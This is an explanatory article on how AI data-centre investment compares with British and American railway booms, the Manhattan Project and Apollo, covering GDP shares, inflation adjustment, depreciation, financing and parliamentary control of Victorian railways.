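# Comparing AI investment with railways, the Manhattan Project and Apollo: what the measures show and where they mislead

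## The comparisons in circulation and the measures behind them

Technology companies have spent heavily since 2023 on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of the money comes from the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. To show how large this buildout is, journalists, investors and economists compare it with big past projects, most often the railways, the Manhattan Project, the interstate highways and the Apollo Moon landings, but their comparisons are hard to reconcile.

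One common claim is that AI has already cost more than Apollo and the Manhattan Project combined. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compared nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013, a Reuters figure, with roughly $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, both in today's prices.

Other writers hold that AI spending is still well below the railroad peak. According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the analyst Paul Kedrosky put AI spending at 1.2% of GDP, compared with 6% for railroads at their peak. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that AI spending was about a fifth of the railroad peak and rising quickly.

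By September 2026 the Wall Street Journal was reporting that AI was on track to become the biggest economic bet in American history, as Goddard (2026) relayed on the Political Wire site in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*. The Journal drew on Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, whose Brookings Institution paper *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projected that AI investment would average 3.63% of GDP a year.

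Each claim follows from the figures behind it. TechRadar's total covers about thirteen years of worldwide AI investment, while the older projects are adjusted only for inflation, so those from much smaller economies look small. Kedrosky divided by GDP, which makes the nineteenth-century railroads look very large, and compared their peak year with AI in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh also divided by GDP but compared averages, using 2025–2032 for AI, most of which had yet to happen, and 1870–1890 for the railroads. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that railroad average as 2.24%, compared with Kedrosky's 6% for the peak year.

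AI's lead over the railroads is also less settled than the headlines suggest. In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh put railroad investment at 2.4% for 1865–1890 and AI investment at 2.8%, a lead of about a sixth. Six months later the estimated lead was more than half. He told a Brookings interviewer in October that the historical figures are measured on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in Fortune (2026) that planned spending of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2–3% of GDP, is staggering but has precedents.

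These comparisons involve six projects. In the 1840s private companies in Britain raised money from the public to build a national railway network, and each line needed an Act of Parliament. Private companies built most of the American railroads between the end of the Civil War in 1865 and 1920, some with federal land and loans. The US government ran the Manhattan Project in secret from 1942 to 1946 and made the first atomic bombs. Congress committed to the Interstate Highway System in 1956, and the states took more than three decades to build it, mostly with federal money. NASA, the American space agency, ran Apollo from 1961 to 1972 and landed astronauts on the Moon six times. The AI buildout began in 2023 and continues.

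### GDP and shares of it

A project's GDP share is its spending in a year divided by that year's GDP. For projects that last several years, writers quote either the peak-year share, which is the highest annual share, or the average share, which is the mean over the project's life as the writer defines it. Neither measure reflects duration. A project that takes 1% of GDP for one year has the same peak and average shares as one that takes 1% for twenty years, though the longer project absorbs twenty times as much of the economy's output.

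Calling project spending a "share" of GDP is also slightly misleading, because GDP counts each good once, at its final value, and excludes imports, while spending totals do neither by default. Tunguz's *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?* (2025), in the notes to a table of historical projects, put Walmart's revenue at 2.2% of GDP, more than the 1.6% given there for AI. But most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers, so its own contribution to GDP is smaller. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) warned against comparing single companies with the whole economy in this way.

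Imports matter more for AI than for railroad track. Most of the computers in American data centres come from abroad, chiefly Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter, calculated that AI investment net of imports contributed only 0.3 percentage points to an annualised growth rate of 4.4%. A GDP share is therefore best read as the size of the spending relative to the economy, and is a poor guide to how much of the economy's own production the project accounts for.

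The numerator is also open to argument. Apricitas added up American investment in data-centre buildings, computers and software of every kind, and got about 3.5% of GDP. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, got about 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. The gap comes almost entirely from what each counts as AI. Juniewicz, who works at the research group Epoch AI, uses its method, which leaves out software, counts only computer spending above the extended 2015–2022 trend, and adds data-centre construction and networking equipment. An accountant's new laptop therefore counts in the Apricitas total, but not in Epoch AI's as long as offices keep buying laptops at the old rate. Both totals are defensible for some purpose, but comparing either with railroad investment requires knowing whether the railroad figure covers only track or also stations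 and locomotives.

Marciniak (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that venture capital, company investment, public research funding and national fixed investment are separate statistical categories, and that comparisons across them can make AI look more exceptional than it is. TechRadar's comparison is open to this objection because it sets money that investors put into AI against the accounts of government programmes. Its claim would probably still hold after a correction, because the gap is so wide.

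### Restating an old sum in today's money

There are two common ways to restate an old cost. Price-adjusted cost answers the question of what the same money would buy now:

price-adjusted cost = old cost × (price index now ÷ price index then)

Share-scaled cost is the sum that would weigh as heavily on today's economy as the old sum did on its own:

share-scaled cost = old cost × (GDP now ÷ GDP then)

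The second formula is equivalent to multiplying the old GDP share by today's GDP. Both formulas follow the general rule in MeasuringWorth's *Seven Ways to Compute the Relative Value of a U.S. Dollar Amount*, which is to multiply the old amount by the factor by which some index has grown. The only decision is which index to use. If the price index covers everything the economy produces, the share-scaled figure divided by the price-adjusted one equals the factor by which real output grew between the two dates. The two measures therefore nearly agree for a project from ten years ago but differ greatly for one from 1870.

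MeasuringWorth, a site that economic historians run, gives Apollo as an example. NASA told Congress in 1966 that the programme would cost $22.7 billion. In today's money that is $194 billion by consumer prices, $148 billion by the GDP deflator (a price index for all output) and $652 billion as a share of GDP. The largest of these is about 41% of TechRadar's $1.6 trillion for AI. The measures differ far more for the Erie Canal, which cost $7 million by 1825. That is $233 million by the deflator, about the price of a few miles of modern motorway, but $245 billion by GDP share, more than the current budget of the US Department of Transportation. Starting the calculation from 1817, when construction began, lowers the deflator figure by 22%.

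The right measure depends on the question. Officer and Williamson, in *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, recommend the share of GDP for judging how important a project was to society as a whole, and prefer the GDP deflator to consumer prices for investment and government projects. Williamson and Cain, in *Defining Measures of Worth*, say that adjusting by consumer prices alone, as nearly everyone does, is often misleading because the index tracks a household's spending on things like food, housing and clothes. The share of GDP looks like the better starting point for questions about political power. A price-adjusted figure is still the natural choice for measuring what a project physically bought.

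### Tunguz's table

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, published the table below in November 2025. It is a good example of these comparisons because it shows price-adjusted cost and GDP share side by side, and Tunguz explains how he calculated them. The last column, added here, is each share multiplied by $30.5 trillion, Tunguz's figure for current US GDP, and rounded.

| Project | Year | Spending (2025 dollars) | % of GDP | Share-scaled to $30.5 trillion |
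|---|---|---|---|---|
| World War II | 1944 | $1,152B | 37.8% | $11,530B |
| World War I | 1918 | $138B | 12.3% | $3,750B |
| New Deal | 1936 | $150B | 7.7% | $2,350B |
| Railroads (peak) | 1870 | $18B | 6.0% | $1,830B |
| Interstate Highways | 1964 | $142B | 2.0% | $610B |
| AI Infrastructure | 2024 | $500B | 1.6% | $490B |
| Telecom Bubble | 2000 | $226B | 1.2% | $370B |
| Manhattan Project | 1945 | $36B | 0.9% | $270B |
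| Apollo Program | 1966 | $59B | 0.7% | $210B |

Tunguz's stated method is to take the single year of highest spending, convert it to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index, and divide the original sum by that year's GDP. In Tunguz's example, the United States spent $63 billion on defence in 1944 out of a GDP of $175 billion, and the same share of today's economy would be $11.5 trillion. The arithmetic contains an error, since $63 billion is 36% of $175 billion, not 37.8%. Some rows have larger problems, such as a one-year Manhattan Project figure that equals TechRadar's figure for the entire project.

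Marciniak reports that American telecommunications companies invested $121 billion in 2000, at the height of the fibre-optic boom, and Tunguz's telecom row evidently rests on a sum of about that size. Consumer prices have risen by a factor of roughly 1.87 since then, which makes the investment worth $226 billion in current dollars. It was also 1.2% of a GDP of about $10 trillion, and the same share of the current $30.5 trillion GDP is about $370 billion. The second figure is 1.6 times the first because the economy has grown by about that factor since 2000, after inflation.

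For the railroads, the same two steps give $18 billion and $1,830 billion, a hundredfold difference. Telecom in 2000 was more than twelve times as large as the railroads in 1870 in price-adjusted dollars, but the railroads were five times as large as telecom as a share of GDP. The ranking reverses because the US economy was small in 1870, so a sum that would be a tiny share of GDP today was a sixteenth of GDP then.

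In the table, AI ranks second by dollar amount, behind World War II, and the railroads rank last. By share of GDP, the railroads rank fourth and AI sixth. Tunguz calculated that AI spending would have to reach $2.1 trillion a year by 2030 to match the railroads' share.

The newspaper story *Data Center Buildout Now the Largest Financial Bet in U.S. History* (Henderson, 2026) put the railroads at $173 billion in today's dollars and more than 2% of GDP over twenty years, and the AI buildout at $10 trillion and nearly 4%. The AI buildout is almost sixty times as large as the railroads in dollars, but less than twice as large as a share of GDP.

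### Budgets, assets and payers

GDP share measures spending on a project against the whole economy, while budget share measures it against the payer's total spending. For a public project the payer is a government, so the same GDP share can take up much more of one government's budget than another's if the governments spend different shares of GDP. A programme that costs 0.5% of GDP takes 2.5% of the budget of a government that spends a fifth of GDP, and 10% of the budget of one that spends a twentieth.

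Companies pay for private projects, but published figures seldom measure investment against their total outlays. The closest common substitute is investment as a proportion of operating cash flow, the cash that a firm's business brings in. This indicates the strain on a company's finances, which a share of GDP does not. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five hyperscalers' investment will rise from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $800 billion in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

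Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as track, plants, buildings and chips. Operating spending is money used up within the year, on wages, power, rented computing and most research. Comparisons mislead when one side includes both and the other includes only capex. The totals for Apollo and the Manhattan Project include the salaries of scientists and engineers, whereas the usual AI figure is the hyperscalers' capex, which Fortune (2026) put at more than $630 billion in 2026 for four companies. National statisticians also treat much software development as investment, so a programmer's salary can be operating spending in the company's books and capital spending in the GDP accounts. This is partly why the Apricitas total is so large.

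Capital assets lose value through wear or obsolescence, and the yearly loss is called depreciation. Subtracting it from gross investment gives net investment, the amount by which the stock of assets grew. If assets lose value evenly, $100 of track that lasts forty years loses $2.50 a year, while $100 of chips that last five years loses $20. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* notes that track from the 1880s was still earning money in the 1920s. AI chips become obsolete much sooner. Two booms with the same gross investment as a share of GDP can therefore leave very different amounts of capital behind. A buildout of short-lived assets also needs new money every few years to stay the same size, and those who supply the money can refuse each time.

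Public financing comes from taxes or government borrowing, and private financing from company earnings, shareholders or lenders. Thompson (2025) contrasts the transcontinental railroads, which Washington backed with loans and land grants from the start, with an AI buildout that the richest private companies overwhelmingly pay for. Mixed cases are common. A land grant or loan guarantee may require no public spending in the year the government makes it, and so may never appear in a GDP share, but it moves part of the risk to taxpayers. Brookings recounts how an OpenAI executive suggested a government guarantee for AI financing, then recast the remark after quick criticism online. Brookings also argues that public support for private builders should come with conditions in the public interest. Whether such support has served the public interest in practice varies by project.

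### Control, safety and leverage

People make these comparisons partly because size seems to matter politically. One might expect a project that takes 3% of GDP to attract more public supervision, and spend more on preventing accidents, than one that takes 0.3%. Testing that idea requires outcomes defined without reference to size.

Political control is the authority of public bodies to start, redirect, put conditions on or stop a project, together with their record of using it. Assessing it means identifying which body held each of those powers and when, then looking for occasions on which it used them against the wishes of the people running the project. Laws alone are weak evidence of control. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act to regulate railroads in 1887, but by Princeton CITP's account its constraints took effect only nearly two decades later. A government can also steer projects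 it does not fund. Marciniak describes two cases that would count as political control although no public money went into the buildings. Ireland's energy regulator requires new data centres to supply generation or storage to match their demand on the grid. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre over its assessment of the local aquifer, and Google withdrew the design and said that a new one would use air cooling.

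Safety share is the fraction of a project's total spending that goes to preventing harm from the project. Harm includes injury to workers, users and bystanders, and damage from whatever the project produces. The best evidence is a budget line for safety, but few projects kept one. Even where they did, it is hard to decide what counts as safety spending. A better brake, for example, prevents collisions and also lets a railway run faster trains, so an accountant could record it as spending on safety or on speed. Where no figure exists, it is fairer to say so and describe what people did, such as the inspectors they hired, the tests they ran, and the equipment they bought or declined to buy, than to invent a percentage.

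Societal leverage is the power of people outside a project to withhold something it needs, such as money, permission, land, electricity, labour or custom. It depends on who held each input, whether the project could have got it elsewhere, and whether anyone's refusal changed what happened. The last two matter because scarcity alone does not give an owner leverage. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that Amazon paid $700 million for 188 acres in Northern Virginia that a homebuilder had assembled for $51 million. The owner profited greatly from the land's scarcity, but Amazon still got the site. Electricity may be different, since a buyer cannot always pay to skip the queue for a grid connection. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft describes grid connections and permits that take several years to secure, and identifies power, rather than land, as the binding constraint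 in many places.

Control and leverage are easy to confuse because both can stop a project. Control comes from law and belongs to public bodies, which can order a project to build in a certain place, cool with air or publish its accounts. Anyone who can refuse the project something it needs has leverage. A farmer who will not sell a field can force a railway to go round it but has no say in where the line goes next, what it charges or whether its boilers are sound. Refusals can still add up to something like an order when people refuse together, as in a strike, or when a lender attaches terms to a loan.

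A refused permit can involve both control and leverage. When a planning authority turns down a data centre, the refusal counts as control because a public body used a legal power. If the authority refused because residents had organised, sued or threatened to vote its members out, the refusal also counts as leverage, credited to the residents. Control and leverage can also exist separately. A secret military project can be under tight government control while almost nobody outside knows enough to withhold anything from it, and a private company can answer to no regulator yet depend every quarter on investors who are free to leave.

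## British railways in the 1840s, private money under Parliament's permission

The British Railway Mania of the 1840s took a larger share of the economy than AI has so far taken in the United States. According to Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, railway companies spent £43.9 million in 1847, the peak year, or 7.3% of GDP. The government paid for practically none of this, but no company could build a line without its own Act of Parliament, so Parliament could still control which lines were built.

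### From prospectus to railway

Promoters started a new railway by registering a company, publishing a prospectus and inviting the public to apply for shares. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 made registration easy, interest rates were low, and good harvests had left people with money to invest. Promoters registered more than 1,200 railway projects in 1845 (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021, *Private Benefits, Public Vices*).

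Investors at first paid only a deposit, typically 5–10% of a share's value, as Esteves and Geisler Mesevage note. On a £20 share the deposit might be £1, which paid for surveys, plans and the campaign for an Act. The company could ask for the other £19 only if Parliament approved the line, and it then made "calls" for the money in stages during construction. Someone with £20 could therefore buy one fully paid share or put down deposits on twenty new ones. A £1 rise in the price of the new shares would double the investor's money, but the investor could face £380 in calls.

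Railway companies needed an Act of Parliament mainly to get the power to force landowners to sell. Landed families dominated Parliament, which insisted on long hearings before letting one private party take another's property. Each company had to submit its route and a list of its subscribers by 30 November for a decision in the next year's session. A House of Commons committee grouped competing lines and sent each group to a smaller committee of five members, who heard from promoters, engineers, local people and opponents. In 1845 the median committee of this kind sat for eight working days. The full House then accepted nearly every recommendation.

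Parliament authorised 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Work usually started about a year after approval and took several years, so spending peaked later than authorisations. The shares in this table are Odlyzko's figures for railway spending divided by his figures for GDP.

| Year | Railway spending (£m) | GDP (£m) | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
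| 1844 | 5.0 | 506 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 537 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 580 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 604 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 580 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 588 | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 534 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Share prices peaked in 1845 and slid until the end of 1849. Many investors struggled to pay the instalments due on their shares, and companies abandoned many schemes, according to the research site Railway Mania. *Crisis Chronicles*, a history series from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces a shortage of credit in these years to a harvest failure in England and Ireland. Britain had to import more food, the Bank of England lost gold paying for it, and the Bank tightened its policy in response. The new lines also earned less than investors had hoped. Average revenue per mile fell from £2,499 in 1845 to £1,833 in 1848. The novelist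 Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had once traded at £120 and were worth £20 by September 1849.

The companies kept building anyway. They had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line seemed better than nothing. The network tripled in length between 1844 and 1850 and reached 10,433 miles by 1860.

Historians disagree about why so many people invested in lines that paid so badly. Odlyzko blames a shared delusion, since investors could have seen from published traffic figures that demand would fall short. Many lines from the 1830s railway boom had done well after it crashed, which encouraged investors to ignore the critics. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, searched extensive investor records and found very few naive investors. Railway insiders invested substantial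 sums and did no better than other experienced investors. Both accounts could be right, because experienced investors can share a mistake. In *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, Campbell and Turner add that established companies also expanded to keep rivals out of their territory.

The companies probably also built too much track. The economic historian Mark Casson estimates that 13,000 miles could have brought the same social benefits as the roughly 20,000 miles Britain ended up with. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that a central plan would have done better in the 1840s, because so few people understood how the economy would grow.

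### How large the boom was

Nobody in 1847 could have calculated the 7.3% figure, because nobody measured GDP and officials began to track railway investment only during the Mania. Modern scholars reconstructed both series from surviving records. Odlyzko took them from published compilations, chiefly by the economic historian B. R. Mitchell, whose *The Coming of the Railway and United Kingdom Economic Growth* (1964) is an early study of railways' effect on the British economy.

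The GDP series leaves out taxes on goods, which makes the railway share look slightly too high. Adding back all £58 million of national taxes would lower the 1847 share to 6.6%. Odlyzko's total for the whole Mania also includes land purchases and legal fees, but buying land only transfers ownership and adds nothing to GDP.

These corrections matter less than the choice between peak and average. Railway investment averaged about 4.5% of GDP over 1845–1850, against a peak of 7.3%. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected 3.63% for AI is also an average, so 4.5% is the fairer comparison. Even so, the peak was remarkable. Railways took half of all British investment in 1847, and 7.3% of today's $30.5 trillion US economy would be about $2.2 trillion in a single year.

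Counting what Parliament authorised, instead of what companies spent, makes the boom look several times larger. Odlyzko gives authorisations in miles, which can be roughly converted into money. By 1850 the companies had invested about £37,000 for every mile then open. At that rate, the 4,538 miles that Parliament authorised in 1846 would have cost about £168 million, or 29% of that year's GDP, while actual spending was 5.2%. The sums named in the Acts were probably lower, because companies almost never built a line for the stated amount. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage say that companies applied for at least double the mileage that Parliament approved, which at the same rate would have cost more than half of a year's GDP.

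Much of the track Parliament authorised was never built. It authorised about 9,400 miles in the four sessions from 1844 to 1847, but the network grew by only about 4,600 miles between 1843 and 1850. By 1860 it had grown by only 8,400 miles since 1843, including lines authorised in other sessions. Totals of announced AI projects need the same caution, because some may never be built.

### Who paid

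Practically all the money for British railways came from private sources, most of it from individuals. Railways' share of the British state's budget was therefore close to zero. Odlyzko says that governments helped to pay for railways everywhere else in the world, including the United States.

The state could hardly have paid for the network itself. Railway spending in 1847 equalled about three-quarters of the national government's tax revenue and more than twice its military spending. The national debt was about £800 million, or 160% of GDP, and over half of all tax revenue went on servicing it. Odlyzko scales the 1847 railway spending to the American economy of 2009 and gets about $1.1 trillion as a share of GDP, but $3.7 trillion as a share of government spending, because the Victorian government taxed and spent a much smaller share of GDP.

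Private finance gave shareholders influence over railway companies, although they mostly used it to demand more railways. At the end of 1846 the directors of the London and South Western Railway had to ask a shareholders' meeting to approve plans for many new branches. One shareholder complained that the directors had been too timid, and the meeting approved the plans unanimously. A couple of years later he accused the directors of corruption. Another shareholder, Alexander Hoyes, had campaigned against the expansion from the start. Other shareholders routinely voted him down, but he persuaded the company to drop some extensions, and the chairman later publicly thanked him.

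### How Parliament used its power

The government did not fund the railways, but Parliament had a legal veto over every line and often used it. Committees considered 210 railway bills in the 1845 session and 508 in 1846, and the Commons approved about half. The Acts normally also set maximum charges, according to The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*.

Parliament did much less to limit the total. The Prime Minister, Robert Peel, told Parliament he doubted whether the public would benefit from so much capital and labour going into one industry, but it still authorised a record mileage in 1846. Authorisations fell to 8 miles in 1850, but by then the companies were in financial trouble, so the shortage of money probably did more to end the boom than the need for permission.

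Many members of Parliament (MPs) also had an interest in the outcome. Esteves and Geisler Mesevage found 42 MPs on the companies' lists of large subscribers in 1845 and 120 in 1846. House rules barred members from judging a line if they had invested in it or if their constituents had a local interest. The researchers found no case of a member sitting on a committee in breach of this rule. But two members could each judge and approve a line that the other wanted, a form of vote trading that political scientists call logrolling.

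Esteves and Geisler Mesevage used the subscriber lists and the proposed routes to identify every case in which two or three members could have traded votes. They then tested whether a member's favoured lines were more likely to pass when those of his possible trading partners passed too, and found a strong link. They estimate that Parliament approved about 73 companies because of vote trading, nearly a quarter of approvals over the two sessions. These companies were worth less on the stock market than others, and investors lost between a third of 1% and 1% of GDP. The evidence is indirect, because the committees did not report individual votes. The estimate also assumes that nothing else made these members' lines pass or fail together.

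The *Railway Regulation Act 1844* was Parliament's most ambitious attempt to control the industry as a whole. It allowed the Treasury to buy any line authorised from that year onwards, once 21 years had passed, for 25 times its average annual profit. A line with an average profit of £40,000 a year would cost £1 million. If a line's profits reached 10% of its paid-up capital, the Treasury could instead cut its fares, as long as it guaranteed the company that 10%.

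These powers were weaker than they looked. Lines authorised before 1844 were exempt, and the Treasury could not act until Parliament had passed a further Act to provide the money. Proposals reprinted by The Victorian Web would have let the government buy lines after 15 years, but the final terms made it wait 21. The 10% threshold soon became irrelevant for most companies. The railways' total revenue, before running costs, was only about 5% of the capital invested in 1850 and under 8% in 1860. No government used the purchase option, and the railways stayed in company hands until nationalisation in 1948.

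The Act's cheap-train duty had a more immediate effect. Companies had to run at least one train each way every weekday that stopped at every station and charged third-class passengers no more than a penny a mile. The train had to average at least 12 miles an hour and provide seats and protection from the weather. A company that refused faced a fine of up to £20 a day. The duty applied to new companies and to established ones that returned to Parliament for new powers, as they had to do to expand. The only cost to the Treasury was the tax it gave up on the cheap fares.

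### Inspectors and safety

There seems to be no estimate of what railway companies spent on safety in the 1840s, so the share of their spending that went to safety is unknown. The law required them to pay for fences along the line and for gates and gatekeepers at level crossings. It also created a small inspectorate. Under the UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1840*, companies had to give a month's notice before opening a line, and the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, could send inspectors to examine the track, stations, engines and carriages. Nobody who had held a post in a railway company within the past year could be an inspector. The Act gave inspectors no power to keep a dangerous line closed.

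Parliament filled that gap two years later with the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*. If an inspector reported that a new line would endanger the public, the Board could postpone its opening for up to a month, and again after each further inspection. In 1858, for example, the Board used this power to delay a section of the Belfast and County Down Railway because the works or working arrangements were incomplete. Companies also had to report, within 48 hours, any accident that seriously injured a member of the public.

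A company that opened a line against the Board's orders faced a fine of £20 a day. The average mile of railway took in nearly £7 a day in 1845, so the fine equalled the daily revenue of about three miles of track. From 1844 the Board had a stronger threat, because it could have the Attorney General take a company to court for breaking railway law.

Inspectors had much less power over lines that were already open. They could suggest improvements, such as continuous brakes that work along the whole train, but could not order companies to adopt them. They gained formal power to investigate train accidents only in 1871, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015). The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* also barred them from interfering in a company's affairs. Continuous automatic brakes became compulsory after a train disaster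 at Armagh, Ireland, killed 80 people in June 1889, according to the same history. Inspectors could not investigate accidents to staff until 1900, although 788 workers had died on the railways in 1874 alone.

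## American railroads from 1865 to 1920, a disputed size and late regulation

The lowest published estimate of American spending on railroads in the late nineteenth century is Van Nieuwerburgh's average of 2.24% of GDP for 1870–1890. Kedrosky and Tunguz both use a peak of 6%. *Railroads, Engines, Chips, and AI*, an article in the newsletter From Poverty to Progress, suggests the highest, 10–20% for some peak years. Most of these figures are consistent with a single set of estimates from 1960, but the 10–20% figure is almost certainly a mistake.

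### Where the 6% comes from

The economist Melville Ulmer estimated railroad investment for each year from 1870. In *The AI Spending Boom Is Huge But Not Unprecedented* (2025, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives), Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox divided Ulmer's estimates by MeasuringWorth's GDP figures. He found that railroad investment averaged 2.4% of GDP over the 1870s and 1880s, peaked at nearly 6% early on, and fell to a low of 0.3% in the depression after 1893.

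Tunguz's footnote also credits Ulmer, through an investment firm's page that appears to reprint Fox's column. Along the way, "approaching 6%" became "6.0%" and gained a date, 1870. The table below divides the spending in Ulmer (1960), *Appendices and Index to "Capital in Transportation, Communications, and Public Utilities"*, by modern estimates of GDP. Net spending is spending minus depreciation.

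| Year | Gross spending ($m) | Net spending ($m) | GDP ($bn) | Gross share | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 380 | 324 | 7.79 | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| 1871 | 420 | 358 | 7.68 | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 1872 | 379 | 306 | 8.21 | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| 1873 | 262 | 181 | 8.68 | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 1874 | 148 | 68 | 8.43 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 1875 | 105 | 27 | 8.05 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 1876 | 104 | 29 | 8.21 | 1.3% | 0.4% |

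These figures peak at 5.5% in 1871. Ahamed's estimate in Fortune is close, with a peak of $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. The $18 billion in Tunguz's table is further off. Consumer prices have risen about 25-fold since 1870, so that year's $380 million would be worth roughly $9.5 billion now, about half his figure.

Even 5.5% is less certain than it looks, because nobody collected national data on railroad investment before 1912. Ulmer worked from companies' returns to state railroad commissions, and took samples for only thirteen years between 1873 and 1911. The earliest sample, for the year to June 1873, covered companies that owned 23% of American railroad property by value. They had spent $77 million, or 8.8% of their property's value, and Ulmer applied that ratio to the whole industry to get $341 million.

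He had no sample for the years before that, so he assumed that spending moved in line with the miles of track added, multiplied by an index of construction costs, and worked backwards from 1873. The railroads added 8,075 miles in the year to June 1871 and 7,948 in the next, which gave estimates of $424 million and $433 million. He averaged the two to get a figure for calendar 1871 and took off about 2% for land, leaving $420 million. The figure for the peak of the American railroad boom is therefore an estimate based on new track and construction costs, using a ratio from 1873.

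Ulmer tested this method on 1912–1928, for which the true figures were known. His single-year estimates were off by 12% on average and 46% at worst. A 12% error in either direction would put the 1871 share at 4.8% or 6.1%. Ulmer called his year-to-year changes before 1910 "rough approximations" and used five-year averages instead (*The Nature and Limitations of the Data*, 1954). The average for 1870–1874 is $318 million a year, or 3.9% of GDP.

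The GDP figures for the early years are also reconstructed. According to MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?*, the official series starts in 1929, and Louis Johnston and Samuel Williamson built the earlier one. If their 1871 figure is 10% too high or too low, the railroad share of GDP changes by about half a percentage point.

### Why the averages differ

The length of the period matters more than any of these errors. Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad average of 2.24% covers 21 years, including the long slump after 1873 and another in the mid-1880s. His AI average of 3.63% covers eight years that he expects to be a continuous boom. Ulmer's figures give 3.9% for the first five years of the 1870s and 3.2% for the first seven, so over periods of similar length, the railroads at their busiest and the projected AI buildout are about the same size. Ulmer's series starts in 1870 and misses the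 late 1860s. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives an average of 2.4% for 1865–1890, which must use another source for the first five years, but the draft doesn't cite one.

Van Nieuwerburgh says his railroad figure may be too low partly because it omits rolling stock, which is an easy omission to make. The economic historian Robert Gallman estimated American output for 1869–1909, and the table of his results in Rhode and Sutch's *Gross national product* has a column for railroad construction. The table includes locomotives and cars in a different column, with all other durable equipment. Anyone who took the railroad column as railroad investment would leave them out.

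Including equipment would not change the comparison much. In Ulmer (1954), *Long-Term Trends*, equipment made up 9% of the railroads' fixed capital in 1880 and 26% in 1917. If it had also been 9% of spending, the 2.24% average would rise to about 2.5%. The true correction is probably larger, because locomotives wear out sooner than embankments, so equipment makes up a larger share of spending than of the capital stock. But equipment would have to be 38% of all spending to raise the average to the 3.63% projected for AI.

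Subtracting depreciation lowers the railroad share by about a third. Gross spending over 1870–1889 came to about $4.9 billion and net spending to $3.2 billion, so Fox's average of 2.4% would be roughly 1.6% in net terms. The gap between gross and net spending was small in the boom, when most of the network was new, and wide in the slumps. From 1895 to 1898 the railroads spent less than their existing assets lost in value.

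All these figures leave out the cost of running trains, unlike the totals for Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which include operating spending. In 1890 the railroads spent about $690 million on operations, three times what they invested.

### The 20% claim

The claim that railroads once took 20% of American GDP circulates widely online. A forum commenter, tripletao, looked for its source and found only a paper on the period before the Civil War, with estimates of 2.93% for the 1850s and 4.31% for 1848–1854. In the 1960s, the economic historian Albert Fishlow reconstructed railroad investment up to 1860. Gallman and Rhode (2020), in *Transportation*, estimated the railroads' capital stock for each decade from 1840 to 1900, but figures taken once every ten years cannot be used to identify a peak year.

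The figure of 20% of GDP for railroads may have started as a share of total investment. The investment firm Alhambra Partners puts the railroads' peak at nearly 6% of GDP but roughly 20% of capital formation, meaning the whole country's investment. Semafor gives a range of 6% to 20% of all American capital spending for railroads in the 1840s. The figure may also come from a misreading of Kedrosky, whom the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2025). Kedrosky wrote that AI capital spending was probably around 20% of peak railroad spending "as a percentage of GDP".

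A rough check rules out the claim for the 1870s. A fifth of GDP in 1871 would have been about $1.5 billion, or 43% of the combined book value of all the country's railroads, but the railroads added only about 13% to their track that year.

### Who paid

Most of the cash came from private investors. Bonds supplied more than three-quarters of the money, according to Ahamed in Fortune, and the companies relied heavily on European investors. David Wells, a federal revenue official, estimated in 1869 that foreigners held about $240 million of American railroad stocks and bonds, about 7% of the railroads' book value. The economist Cleona Lewis put the 1914 figure at $4.2 billion, nearly a quarter of book value.

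Lenders could stop a railroad's construction by declining to buy its next bond. In 1873 a financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell American railroad bonds, just as the companies were issuing more of them. Jay Cooke's bank, which was raising money for the Northern Pacific Railway, failed that September. Railroad spending fell by three-quarters between 1871 and 1876. After 1893 annual spending fell again, from $433 million to $48 million in three years. Ulmer (1954), *Long Cycles*, finds that each of the industry's major investment peaks coincided with an unusually severe business downturn or followed one after a moderate interval. No public authority ever cut railroad building by nearly as much.

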